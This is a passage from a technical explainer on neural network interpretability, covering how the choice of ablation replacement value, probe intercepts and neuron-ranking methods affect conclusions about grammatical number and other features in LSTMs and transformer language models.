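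The balance of the reference data matters for the same reason. The mean is minus the share of reference sentences that are singular, so if that share were below a third, mean ablation would also make this unit look like a singular unit.

Scoring sentences in pairs, as Yao and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Whichever constant the experimenter uses, the model chooses the same verb for both sentences in a pair, so the pair is never scored as correct. The agreement gap, averaged over singular and plural sentences, likewise falls from 1.5 to 0 for every constant. The choice of constant matters most when researchers compare conditions one by one, which is how they label a unit "singular" or "plural".

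The log loss shows how much of the damage comes from a misleading value. A model with no information about number can do no better than give each verb a probability of one half, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Losing the information therefore raises the loss by 0.47. Replacing the value with zero adds another 0.12, and resampling adds another 0.28, because they push the model towards a particular verb that is often wrong.

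The constant −1/3 is best when the loss compares the model's output with the correct verb. Li and Janson normally compare the output with the intact model's predictions instead. Since this model is more confident about singular verbs than plural ones, the best constant by KL divergence is about −0.43. With that constant, the model always gives the singular verb a slightly higher probability, so the unit again looks like a plural unit when measured by accuracy.

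### The two number units of the LSTM

When Lakretz and colleagues set unit 776 or unit 988 of the LSTM to zero, each ablation impaired agreement for only one grammatical number. The gate activity and stored values they recorded suggest why. Unit 988 stores a clearly negative value at a singular subject, and unit 776 does so at a plural one. If each unit stays near zero when the subject has the other number, setting it to zero hardly affects how the model processes those sentences. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require repeating the ablation with replacement values other than zero.

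In the invented example used earlier, the singular unit had a hidden-state value of −0.72 and raised the log-odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 2.9. If its value after a plural subject is 0, zeroing the unit lowers those log-odds by 2.9 after singular subjects and has no effect after plural ones. Replacing the value with its mean, −0.36, lowers them by 1.4 after singular subjects and raises them by 1.4 after plural ones, where "greets" is wrong, so the unit would matter equally for singular and plural subjects.

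The labels "singular unit" and "plural unit" still describe when each unit stores a value, but the finding that each unit matters for only one grammatical number may depend on using zero as the replacement. Zero is a better candidate for a neutral value in the seven Italian networks whose main unit was positive for one number and negative for the other, because it lies between the two values.

### A singular default in the LSTM's weights

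The effect of a replacement value also depends on what the network adds regardless of the subject, like the −1 in the formula for d. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) measured this contribution in the same English LSTM. The method splits every activation into a part that comes from chosen words and a part that comes from elsewhere, without overwriting anything, and follows both parts through the LSTM's equations up to the scores of the verbs.

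The difficult step is dividing the output of a sigmoid or tanh among its inputs, because applying the function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each input and adding the results. Jumelet and colleagues add the inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over all possible orders (the Shapley value, from game theory). They treat the learned constants in the gates, which they call intercepts, as one of the inputs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct verb scores higher than the incorrect one when only some contributions count.

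| Sentence up to the verb | Intact | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| the boys | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

Given only the intercepts, the LSTM nearly always chooses the singular verb after a prepositional phrase, whatever the subject. A plural subject's contribution is enough to produce the plural verb, but a singular subject's contribution is less reliable on its own. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the default and a plural verb requires explicit evidence from the subject.

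This is surprising because the plural forms of the test verbs occur more than five times as often as the singular forms in the LSTM's training text. The constants in the output layer favour plural verbs, as the frequencies would suggest, but the constants in the gates outweigh them.

The singular default weakens the evidence from errors on plural subjects, because any ablation that destroyed number information indiscriminately could hurt plural subjects alone. But no single default explains why zeroing unit 776 hurt plurals while zeroing unit 988 hurt singulars. The model may also need unit 988 despite the singular default. After "the boy near the cars", the units that track the latest noun favour the plural verb, and unit 988 may be needed to counter them.

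The exact percentages depend on how the method divides credit. In an earlier version of the analysis, the intercepts always came first, which gave them a larger share. Accuracy for "the boy" without intercepts was 7.7% in that version, instead of 69.7%. Both versions showed a preference for the singular, so it is much safer to conclude that the default exists than to say how large it is.

The LSTM also has a default for pronouns. The intercepts almost always favoured "he" over "she", even in sentences with two female referents. The intact model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences when those referents were unambiguous, such as "the woman", but in 84.6% when they were stereotypically female jobs, such as "the nurse". An ablation that removed all gender information from the model would mostly impair predictions in sentences about women, and the ablated units would appear to encode feminine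 gender. This default, unlike the one for number, matches frequency in the training text, where "he" is nearly four times as common as "she".

Jumelet and colleagues also had to choose a starting state for the LSTM. They used the activations that follow a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which gave better results than zeros. This is a small piece of direct evidence that zero was not a neutral state for this network.

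### Marked plurals in transformers

Linguists call a form marked if it carries something its counterpart lacks. "Boys" is "boy" plus an ending, so the plural of an English noun is marked and the singular is the default. A network could encode number in the same way, with a feature that is present for plurals and absent for singulars. Linguists call such a code privative, as opposed to one with a separate sign for each value.

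Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a largely privative code in Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the Pythia family. They trained sparse autoencoders on its components and looked for features whose values differed between pairs such as "the dog in the park" and "the dogs in the park". They then gave a feature the value it had in the other sentence of the pair, which is a counterfactual replacement. To measure the effect they used B, a weighted preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs. For a change from plural to singular, the strength of a feature is

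strength = (B after the swap − B of the plural sentence) / (B of the singular sentence − B of the plural sentence)

A strength of 1 means that changing this one feature has the same effect on the verbs as making the noun singular. The measure for the opposite change starts from the singular sentence.

In three of their four sets of sentences, all the noun features the researchers found were high for plurals and low for singulars. In the fourth set, which had long relative clauses, some features were high for singulars. When they repeated the search in the word embeddings (the vectors a model starts with) of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, they found one feature that was high for singulars, in Llama. The table gives the strengths of the leading plural feature in each model.

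| Model | Prepositional phrase: plural to singular | Prepositional phrase: singular to plural | Relative clause: plural to singular | Relative clause: singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Removing the plural works better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama. So the evidence for a marked plural in Llama is that it has almost no singular features, not the size of the effects.

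The strengths also don't sum to 1, as shares of a whole would. For Pythia's eight embedding features on one set of relative clauses, the strengths from plural to singular sum to 3.6, evidently because changing any one of several features removes much of the same plural signal. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that many of their features overlap in direction and that the autoencoder may have split single features into several.

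An autoencoder could also make a symmetric code look one-sided. Suppose a direction has the value 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. An autoencoder with a built-in offset of −1 can represent both with a single plural feature of strength 2, which is inactive for singulars. This would be wasteful if other words had the value 0, because the feature would have to be active for them too, at strength 1. Yao and colleagues' number neurons in pythia-1b, which hardly respond to singular nouns, are evidence for a one-sided code that doesn't depend on an autoencoder.

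Later in Pythia-70M, the encoding of number is less one-sided. A feature in the output layer promotes singular verbs by default, and plural nouns act mainly by suppressing it. But another feature, found between the noun and the verb, has high activation after singular subjects and inhibits the plural verb.

If the plural is the marked form, plural nouns should interfere more than singular ones, since a singular noun adds little to the model's representation that could compete. Pythia-70M's behavior fits this. In phrases like "the lawyers that the minister", a plural feature from "lawyers" spreads to the words of the relative clause and interferes with the singular verb that "minister" requires. Removing the feature from those words reduced the interference, and there was less interference when the first noun was singular and the second plural. The LSTM's results are mixed. It does worse on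 "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car", but worst on "the boys near Pat", where the interfering noun is singular.

Suppose a feature is active for plural nouns and zero for singular ones. Most words leave it at zero, so setting it to zero doesn't put the model in an unusual state, but it does make the model represent a plural noun as singular. Ablating the feature would therefore hurt performance only on plural subjects, even though the feature distinguishes singular from plural.

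### Zero and mean in the same models

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the replacement changed their results on BLiMP. They repeated the ablation of the top 1% of units in seven models with a mean in place of zero. The average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Units set to | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

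Ablating the selected units still does more damage than ablating random ones, but the margin shrinks to about a third of its previous size. Someone who looked only at the selected units would conclude that the replacement value made no difference.

The effects of replacing activations with zero and with their mean, measured on the 67 test sets, correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five high correlations are weak evidence that the two replacements are interchangeable, because the mean activations in those models were only about 0.0001 or smaller, which made the replacements nearly identical. GPT-2 is a much better test because its means were often far from zero, and there the two replacements matched only moderately in which test sets they harmed most.

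The averages suggest that random units, chosen without regard to grammar, matter most here. If the random controls hardly changed in the five models with tiny means, then Gemma and GPT-2 must account for nearly all of the rise from 1.68 to 5.82, which would be an average of about 14 extra points each.

The paper describes the mean in this test as the mean over all units in all layers, which would be a single number rather than the usual separate average for each unit. If one unit is always near 5 and another always near −5, their joint mean is 0, which is far from normal for both. Using each unit's own mean could give different results, even in the five models where zero and the mean agreed.

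Other studies from 2026 report that their conclusions hold with a different replacement value. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) set the circuits for six tasks to zero in five models. With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating other tasks' circuits (5.4 points with a different way of finding circuits). They report the same conclusions with mean ablation. Such comparisons should be fairly robust, because general damage from the replacement affects both sides and partly cancels out.

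In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights rather than activations and scored the resulting text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damaging attention produced a different mix of symptoms than damaging MLPs. Setting the weights to their means instead of zero gave qualitatively similar results. This is weak evidence about replacement values for single units, because giving many weights in a matrix the same value destroys most of what the matrix computes, whatever the value.

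### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that researchers who ablate a component want to know how well the model could have done without it. A replacement can lower performance by deleting information the model needed or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Only the drop caused by deletion reflects the component's importance, so the best replacement minimises spoofing.

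Every total ablation deletes all information about the sentence, so if one constant gives a lower loss than another replacement, the extra loss must come from what the other replacement inserted. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the losses of the values it might take, so it can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. In the worked example, resampling gives a loss of 0.97 and the best constant gives 0.69.

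Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated attention heads and MLPs one at a time and compared the increases in loss. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaced the names in each prompt with random ones.

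| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss increase as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The ratios may be less extreme in other models, since Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found the weakest agreement between zero and mean ablation in a larger GPT-2. The high correlation with counterfactual ablation is encouraging, but counterfactual ablation is also imperfect and is not a ground truth.

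Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent, separately for each component and task. The constant also depends on the mixture of sentences in the data. If 80% of the sentences in the worked example had plural subjects, the constant with the lowest log loss would be about +0.13, which makes the plural verb four times as likely as the singular one. That would be the best prediction without information about the subject, but the model would choose the wrong verb in every singular sentence. An optimal constant therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment of singulars and plurals.

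### Activations that never occur in normal use

The unit in the example outputs only −1 or 0, so it never produces the mean or any of the optimal constants. This causes no problem there because d changes smoothly with a. But if the next layer had a threshold and responded to anything above −0.8 as if it were 0, replacing the unit's output with the mean, −0.5, would have the same effect as a plural subject.

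Resampling gives a single unit a possible value, but can still create an impossible combination of values across units. In the LSTM, copying unit 988's value from a singular sentence into a plural one would leave both number units strongly negative, as if the subject were singular and plural at once. The units' mutual inhibition normally helps prevent this. Li and Janson list such conflicts as a form of spoofing, because inconsistent information can make the later activations that depend on it incoherent.

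Miller and colleagues prefer mean and resampling ablation because these methods keep activations closer to their usual distribution than zeroing or adding noise does. They don't recommend one method for every purpose, and argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Roll and colleagues are more cautious about the same problem. They describe their lesion results as a "controlled stress test" and do not infer from them what a component normally does.

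### The neutral point of a probe

A logistic probe also has a neutral point, where w · h + b = 0 and it gives singular and plural equal probability. Its intercept b therefore determines which activations count as neutral. Training sets this point to fit the labels, and it may differ from the point where the language model gives singular and plural equal probability.

For the unit in the worked example, a probe trained on balanced data might learn

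score for plural = 6a + 3

This gives −3 for singular subjects and 3 for plural ones. At the mean, a = −0.5, the probe gives singular and plural equal probability, but the model gives the singular verb a higher probability than the plural. At the model's neutral point, a = −1/3, the probe gives the plural a probability of 0.73. A researcher who used the probe to find a neutral replacement would choose −0.5, and the ablated model would then fail on every plural sentence.

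The balance of the classes also affects the intercept. If activations contain no information about number and 80% of the training examples are plural, the best probe has w = 0 and b = log 4, and gives every example a 0.8 probability of being plural. Its accuracy is 80% on data with the same balance, which is why chance level depends on the balance. The mass-mean probe that Li and Kim used has no intercept, but it centres the data on their mean, so its neutral point is the mean. With 80% plurals, the mean in the example would move from −0.5 to −0.2. In noisy data, more plurals would then fall on the singular side of the mean.

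Because a probe has an intercept, its accuracy also doesn't depend on which number is marked. If the unit's activation is −1 for singulars and 0 for plurals, adding 1 to every activation would make it 0 for singulars and 1 for plurals. A probe would reach the same accuracy with the same weight and a new intercept. But zero ablation would hurt the plural sentences instead of the singular ones, if the next layer's constants changed to keep the intact model the same. To find out which number is marked, researchers could apply the probe to words that have no number and see whether they resemble singulars or plurals.

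Some measures of a probe don't depend on the neutral point. The AUC that Lakretz and colleagues used only compares the scores of plural examples with those of singular ones, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

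## Neurons a probe selects and neurons the model uses

A probe usually takes a whole layer as input, whereas ablating a single neuron tests only that neuron. To compare the two methods neuron by neuron, researchers have to use the probe to rank neurons by how well they reveal a linguistic feature. They can then ablate the top-ranked neurons to test whether the model also depends on them.

### Three ways to rank neurons

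Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons by the size of a linear probe's weights. To the usual probe loss they added two penalties on the weights:

λ₁ Σ|w_i| + λ₂ Σ w_i²

The λ₁ penalty pushes many weights to zero, and the λ₂ penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons. The neuron with the largest |w_i| ranks first.

They tested the ranking on two LSTM networks, one for translation and one for language modelling. They kept only the top or bottom 10% of neurons and either set the others to zero in the trained probe's input or trained a new probe on the neurons they kept. The table shows accuracy (in %) on English parts of speech.

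| Neurons kept | Translation, same probe | Translation, new probe | Language model, same probe | Language model, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

The bottom neurons look almost useless in the same-probe test, partly because neurons with small weights can't contribute much to that probe's score. A new probe trained on the same neurons in the translation network scores 80.6%. Some of that score may come from recognising words, since giving every word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%.

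Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, rank neurons by how well a probe performs with them. They start with the single best neuron, then repeatedly add the one that most improves the probe's predictions on held-out data. An ordinary probe would need retraining for every candidate, or about 38,000 times to choose 50 of BERT's 768 neurons. They avoid this by modelling the activations of each class as a multivariate normal distribution:

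p(h | plural) = N(μ_plural, Σ_plural)

Here μ contains each neuron's mean and Σ their covariances. Bayes' rule combines this formula with the matching one for singulars to give the probability of a plural. Deleting neurons' entries from μ and Σ gives the probe for the remaining neurons, so one round of training is enough. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduces another probe that avoids testing every combination of neurons.

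In the final layer of multilingual BERT, a probe needed on average only about 35 of the 768 neurons to predict features such as number and tense reasonably well across 36 languages. Adding more neurons helped only a little. Two neurons largely separated the English past tense from the present. A few neurons are therefore enough to read a feature, though the other neurons may also encode it. The probe can also miss informative neurons whose activations are far from normally distributed.

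Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a ranking they call Probeless, which requires no training. For a feature with two values, the score of neuron i is

r_i = |mean of neuron i for plurals − mean of neuron i for singulars|

These scores are the absolute weights of a mass-mean probe, which Li and Kim used for grammaticality. Each score depends only on its own neuron, unlike the weights of a logistic probe.

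### Two neurons with the same information

Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, while neuron 2 is 2 for plurals and −2 for singulars. All three probes in the table give plurals a score of 2 and singulars a score of −2:

| Probe | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| uses neuron 1 only | 2 | 0 |
| smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 1 |
| smallest sum of squared weights | 0.4 | 0.8 |

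The probes make identical predictions, but neuron 1 can have all the weight or none of it. With either penalty, neuron 2 ranks first because it has a larger range and so needs a smaller weight to produce the same score.

Suppose that the next layer of the model uses only neuron 1. Both penalties put the wrong neuron first, and so does the class-mean ranking, because the class means differ by 2 for neuron 1 and by 4 for neuron 2. Greedy selection could start with either neuron, and adding the other would not improve the probe. A researcher can't tell from the activations alone which neuron the model uses, because the two always change together, and so has to change one without the other.

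When neurons are correlated, a probe can also give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the feature, as in the earlier example of a unit that cancels another unit's noise. The class-mean ranking avoids this mistake because such a neuron has the same mean for singulars and plurals. But the ranking ignores how much a neuron varies within each class. A normally distributed neuron with means of 3 and −3 and a standard deviation of 10 would rank above both neurons in the example, though by itself it separates singulars from plurals with only 62% accuracy.

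Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn that rankings by weight are sensitive to correlations, variance and the penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a logistic probe for truthfulness. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength. Yet of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, only about 23 remained in the top 30 with a weak penalty, 18 with a stronger one and 4 with the strongest.

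Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, choose the penalties by searching for values that keep the full probe accurate and give a large accuracy gap between the top and bottom fifths of the neuron ranking. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the search still optimises how well a probe can read the feature, not how much the model uses the neurons.

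Durrani and colleagues also found that a probe using only 499 of BERT's 9,984 neurons across all layers identified parts of speech with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.2% using all of them. But they report that many different sets of neurons carry the same information, so finding one such set doesn't establish that the model stores the feature there.

### Good classifiers with bad rankings

Researchers often test a ranking of neurons by giving the top neurons to the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They therefore paired both the linear and the Gaussian classifier with seven rankings: by weight, by greedy Gaussian selection, by class means, the reverse of each, and a random order.

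They tested all 14 pairs on multilingual BERT with up to 150 of a layer's 768 neurons. The data covered nine languages and 13 attributes, such as number, gender and tense. Across layers 2, 7 and 12, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In other cases the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian one, and the Gaussian classifier's accuracy could fall below that of always guessing the most common class.

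Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian classifier's successes partly to memorisation, because it was less selective than the linear one. It did especially well on parts of speech, where memorising a limited set of function words helps. Its failures came from activations that don't fit a normal distribution. In both cases, the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the ranking was good.

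Comparing rankings with the same classifier is more informative. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian method's ranking than the ranking from its own weights, but with larger sets its own ranking was better. The class-mean ranking was usually the worst of the three.

### Zeroing and shifting the selected neurons

A network may not need a neuron that responds strongly to a feature. In an early study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for a class in an image classifier did not predict its importance to the network's performance. Dalvi and colleagues point to later work in which ablating single units did affect the recognition of particular kinds of object. A unit can be important for one class but make little difference to overall performance.

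The same problem limits Dalvi and colleagues' ablation test. They compared the part-of-speech ranking with one that ranks neurons higher if similar neurons appear in separately trained networks. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in the cross-network ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered BLEU by only 0.5 points.

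Ablating the neurons at the top of the part-of-speech ranking lowered BLEU less than ablating those at the top of the cross-network ranking, but more than ablating those at the bottom of the cross-network ranking. So the neurons that best reveal parts of speech are not the ones that matter most for translation. But BLEU doesn't show which errors the model makes, so the test can't establish whether the model uses those neurons for parts of speech.

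Antverg and Belinkov used a more specific measure. They altered the activations of every word that has the attribute under study and counted how often multilingual BERT then produced the right word in the wrong form. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not. They didn't hide the original words from BERT, so the experiment tests how it reproduces a word's own form, not whether the number of a subject affects the verb.

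Setting neurons to zero had very little effect. In most combinations, the researchers could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the error rate. When errors did appear, BERT mostly produced common words such as "and", then meaningless punctuation after 600 to 700 neurons had been zeroed. The three rankings hardly differed, and starting from the bottom of a ranking sometimes worked better than starting from the top.

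They then shifted the neurons towards the other value of the attribute. To change a singular word to a plural, they used

new h_i = h_i + α_i × (mean of neuron i for plurals − mean of neuron i for singulars)

The coefficient α_i is 8 for the top neuron in the ranking and falls to 0 for the last. The table shows the effect of altering the top 50 neurons of the class-mean ranking for Spanish gender in layer 2.

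| Change to the 50 neurons | All errors | Right word in the wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

About three quarters of the errors after shifting were the intended kind, which is good evidence that the later layers use the gender information in these neurons. Zeroing the same neurons had almost no effect, probably because the other 718 neurons still indicated the word and its gender. Zero may also be a poor replacement value for some of the zeroed neurons.

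The two interventions also differ greatly in size. In the two-neuron example, zeroing neuron 2 after a plural changes its value from 2 to 0. Shifting it towards the singular with a coefficient of 8 changes its value to −30, far below its normal singular value of −2. The researchers tried coefficients from 1 to 12 and found that low ones changed few word forms, while high ones caused more unrelated errors.

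Shifting and zeroing are not equally strong tests of these neurons. Shifting adds strong evidence for the other gender, which can override what the remaining neurons encode. The zeroing result suggests that BERT doesn't depend on these neurons.

### A test that may favour one ranking

Antverg and Belinkov used shifting to compare the rankings in English, Spanish and French. The table shows their results for grammatical number in multilingual BERT, as the percentage of words that changed to the wrong form. Each percentage is from the point where altering more neurons stopped raising it much, with the number of neurons altered in brackets.

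| Language and layer | By weight | Gaussian | By class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2 | 4 (70) | 2 (60) | 6 (90) |
| English, 7 | 9 (50) | 7 (30) | 11 (50) |
| English, 12 | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |
| Spanish, 2 | 28 (110) | 19 (100) | 35 (60) |
| Spanish, 7 | 26 (50) | 20 (40) | 25 (30) |
| Spanish, 12 | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
| French, 2 | 19 (110) | 9 (150) | 25 (60) |
| French, 7 | 18 (50) | 17 (30) | 20 (30) |
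| French, 12 | 7 (110) | 11 (150) | 33 (120) |

Of the 24 combinations, including those for tense and gender, the class-mean ranking had the highest percentage in 19 and the weight ranking in five. The Gaussian ranking, which was best at probing with few neurons, never came first. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the class-mean ranking tends to select neurons that the model uses, and that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

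English number was hard to change with any ranking. This may be because many English verb forms, such as "made", are the same in the singular and the plural, so a change in number would often not show in the output.

The comparison may favour the class-mean ranking, because the shift uses the same differences between means that this ranking sorts by. The ranking's top neurons therefore move further than any other set of the same size. In the two-neuron example, the top coefficient of 8 moves neuron 2 by 32 but would move neuron 1 by 16. If the model were equally sensitive to both neurons, ranking neuron 2 first would produce twice the effect of ranking neuron 1 first.

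The random ranking doesn't control for this, because randomly chosen neurons usually have smaller differences between their means and so move less. The same bias could help explain why the weight ranking beat the Gaussian one, since the weight ranking's top 100 neurons usually overlapped more with the class-mean ranking's than the Gaussian ranking's did.

However, shifting some neurons further than others is not necessarily unfair. With a coefficient of 1, each neuron would move by the usual difference between its activations for singular and plural words, and a neuron with a larger difference may contribute more to the model's output. And shifting a neuron that later layers don't use has no effect, no matter how far it moves.

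Results from a second multilingual model, XLM-R, show that the bias doesn't guarantee success. The class-mean ranking was best in 11 combinations there and the weight ranking in eight, with five ties at the reported precision. In models trained on a single language, the class-mean ranking was best in most combinations.

A fairer comparison would shift each set of neurons by the same total distance. Another would give each neuron the value it has in the same sentence with the other grammatical number, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did with features in Pythia-70M. The existing results are good evidence that neurons that work well for probing don't necessarily work well for changing the output, but weaker evidence about which ranking best finds the neurons a model uses.

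### A truthfulness probe in a newer model

Tiwari and colleagues compared probe rankings with ablation in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, studying truthfulness rather than a grammatical feature. They asked the model whether factual statements were true or false and instructed it to answer incorrectly. They used a probe direction whose calculation involves no penalty, which avoids the instability they found in the logistic probe.

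They split the activations of layer 20 into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways:

probe score of feature i = |w · d_i|

gradient score of feature i = average of |∂M / ∂f_i|

Here w is the probe's direction, d_i is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream, f_i is the feature's activation, and M is the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small share.

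The researchers then removed features from the residual stream and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

The margin was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other half, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to the typical difference.

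Another comparison helps explain why the probe score did so badly. The researchers selected another 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's output, based on both their directions and how active they were. The table shows the results, with the change in the probe's reading relative to its original size.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
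| 16 by contribution to the probe | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 by probe score | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 by gradient score | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 at random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, barely more than removing the 16 features chosen by contribution. Choosing those features required only the probe and the activations, not the model's answers. A probe can therefore lead researchers to features the model uses, as long as they consider how active each feature is. A feature can line up well with the probe's direction but be inactive on nearly every sentence, so removing it has almost no effect.

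Gradient scores have a similar weakness. They measure how much a tiny change in a feature would affect the answer, so a feature can score high even if it is normally close to zero and removing it would change little. Calling the gradient ranking "causal" would be misleading, since removing its top features changed no more answers than removing the probe's.

Tiwari and colleagues argue that effects on the probe's output are opposite to effects on the model's answers. The table only partly supports this, because the features chosen by contribution had the largest effect on both.

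It is also unclear how closely the changed answers relate to truthfulness. In one test on 800 statements, the intact model answered "True" to 710. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four in the other direction. This is partly because there were more "True" answers to change, but the rates also differed, with 12% of "True" answers changing and 4% of "False" ones. The removed features may favour the answer "True" regardless of the facts, and the model may lean towards "False" without them.

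### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Researchers can also start with neurons that influence the model's predictions and then check whether they have anything to do with grammar. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, did this for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama-3-8B. They estimated each MLP neuron's influence on the category of the next word as

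(f / 10) × Σ ∂P(k f / 10) / ∂f, for k from 1 to 10

Here f is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the category. The sum runs in ten steps from near zero to the neuron's actual activation, so it approximates the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. Unlike the gradient score in the truthfulness study, it accounts for how active the neuron is.

The researchers kept neurons that were often influential and whose influence was uneven across the four categories. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the category of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. The rate ranged from 22.3% for nouns to 59.2% for adjectives.

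These neurons affect the model's predictions, but the test doesn't show that they matter specifically for parts of speech, because the selection favours neurons that strongly influence predictions in general. As with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' units, a stricter control would compare neurons selected for one category with those selected for another.

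## Removing everything a probe can read

Zeroing neurons that a probe has selected also damages every other feature those neurons carry. A more precise method is to remove the probe's direction itself. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, single-direction ablation replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The product h · w measures how far h lies along w, and h′ has no component in that direction. The table compares removing that component with zeroing a unit, using the invented layer, which encodes number as unit 1 minus unit 2 and "living" as their sum.

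| Noun | Intact | Number direction removed | Unit 1 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| boy | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| cars | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| car | (−2, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

Removing the direction makes "boys" identical to "boy" and "cars" identical to "car", but leaves people and things as far apart as before. Zeroing unit 1 makes "boys" identical to "car", which damages both features without removing either.

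### Why one direction is often not enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example where single-direction ablation fails. Suppose a layer holds a two-valued feature y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first unit. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y from the second unit without loss.

This ablation ruins the model's output if the rest of the model uses the first unit, and doesn't change it if the rest of the model uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because y was available throughout. To find out whether an ablation has removed a feature, a researcher has to train a new probe on the ablated activations.

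The problem is not limited to exact copies. Let δ be the difference between the average activations for plurals and for singulars. After the ablation, this difference is

δ′ = δ − (δ · w)w

which is zero only if w points along δ. A trained probe often points elsewhere, because its weights also have to cancel noise. For example, let unit 1 be y + n and unit 2 be n, where y is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and n is 1 or −1 at random. The best probe is unit 1 minus unit 2, but the averages differ only in unit 1, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of the difference in place.

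### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove directions until linear probes fail. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
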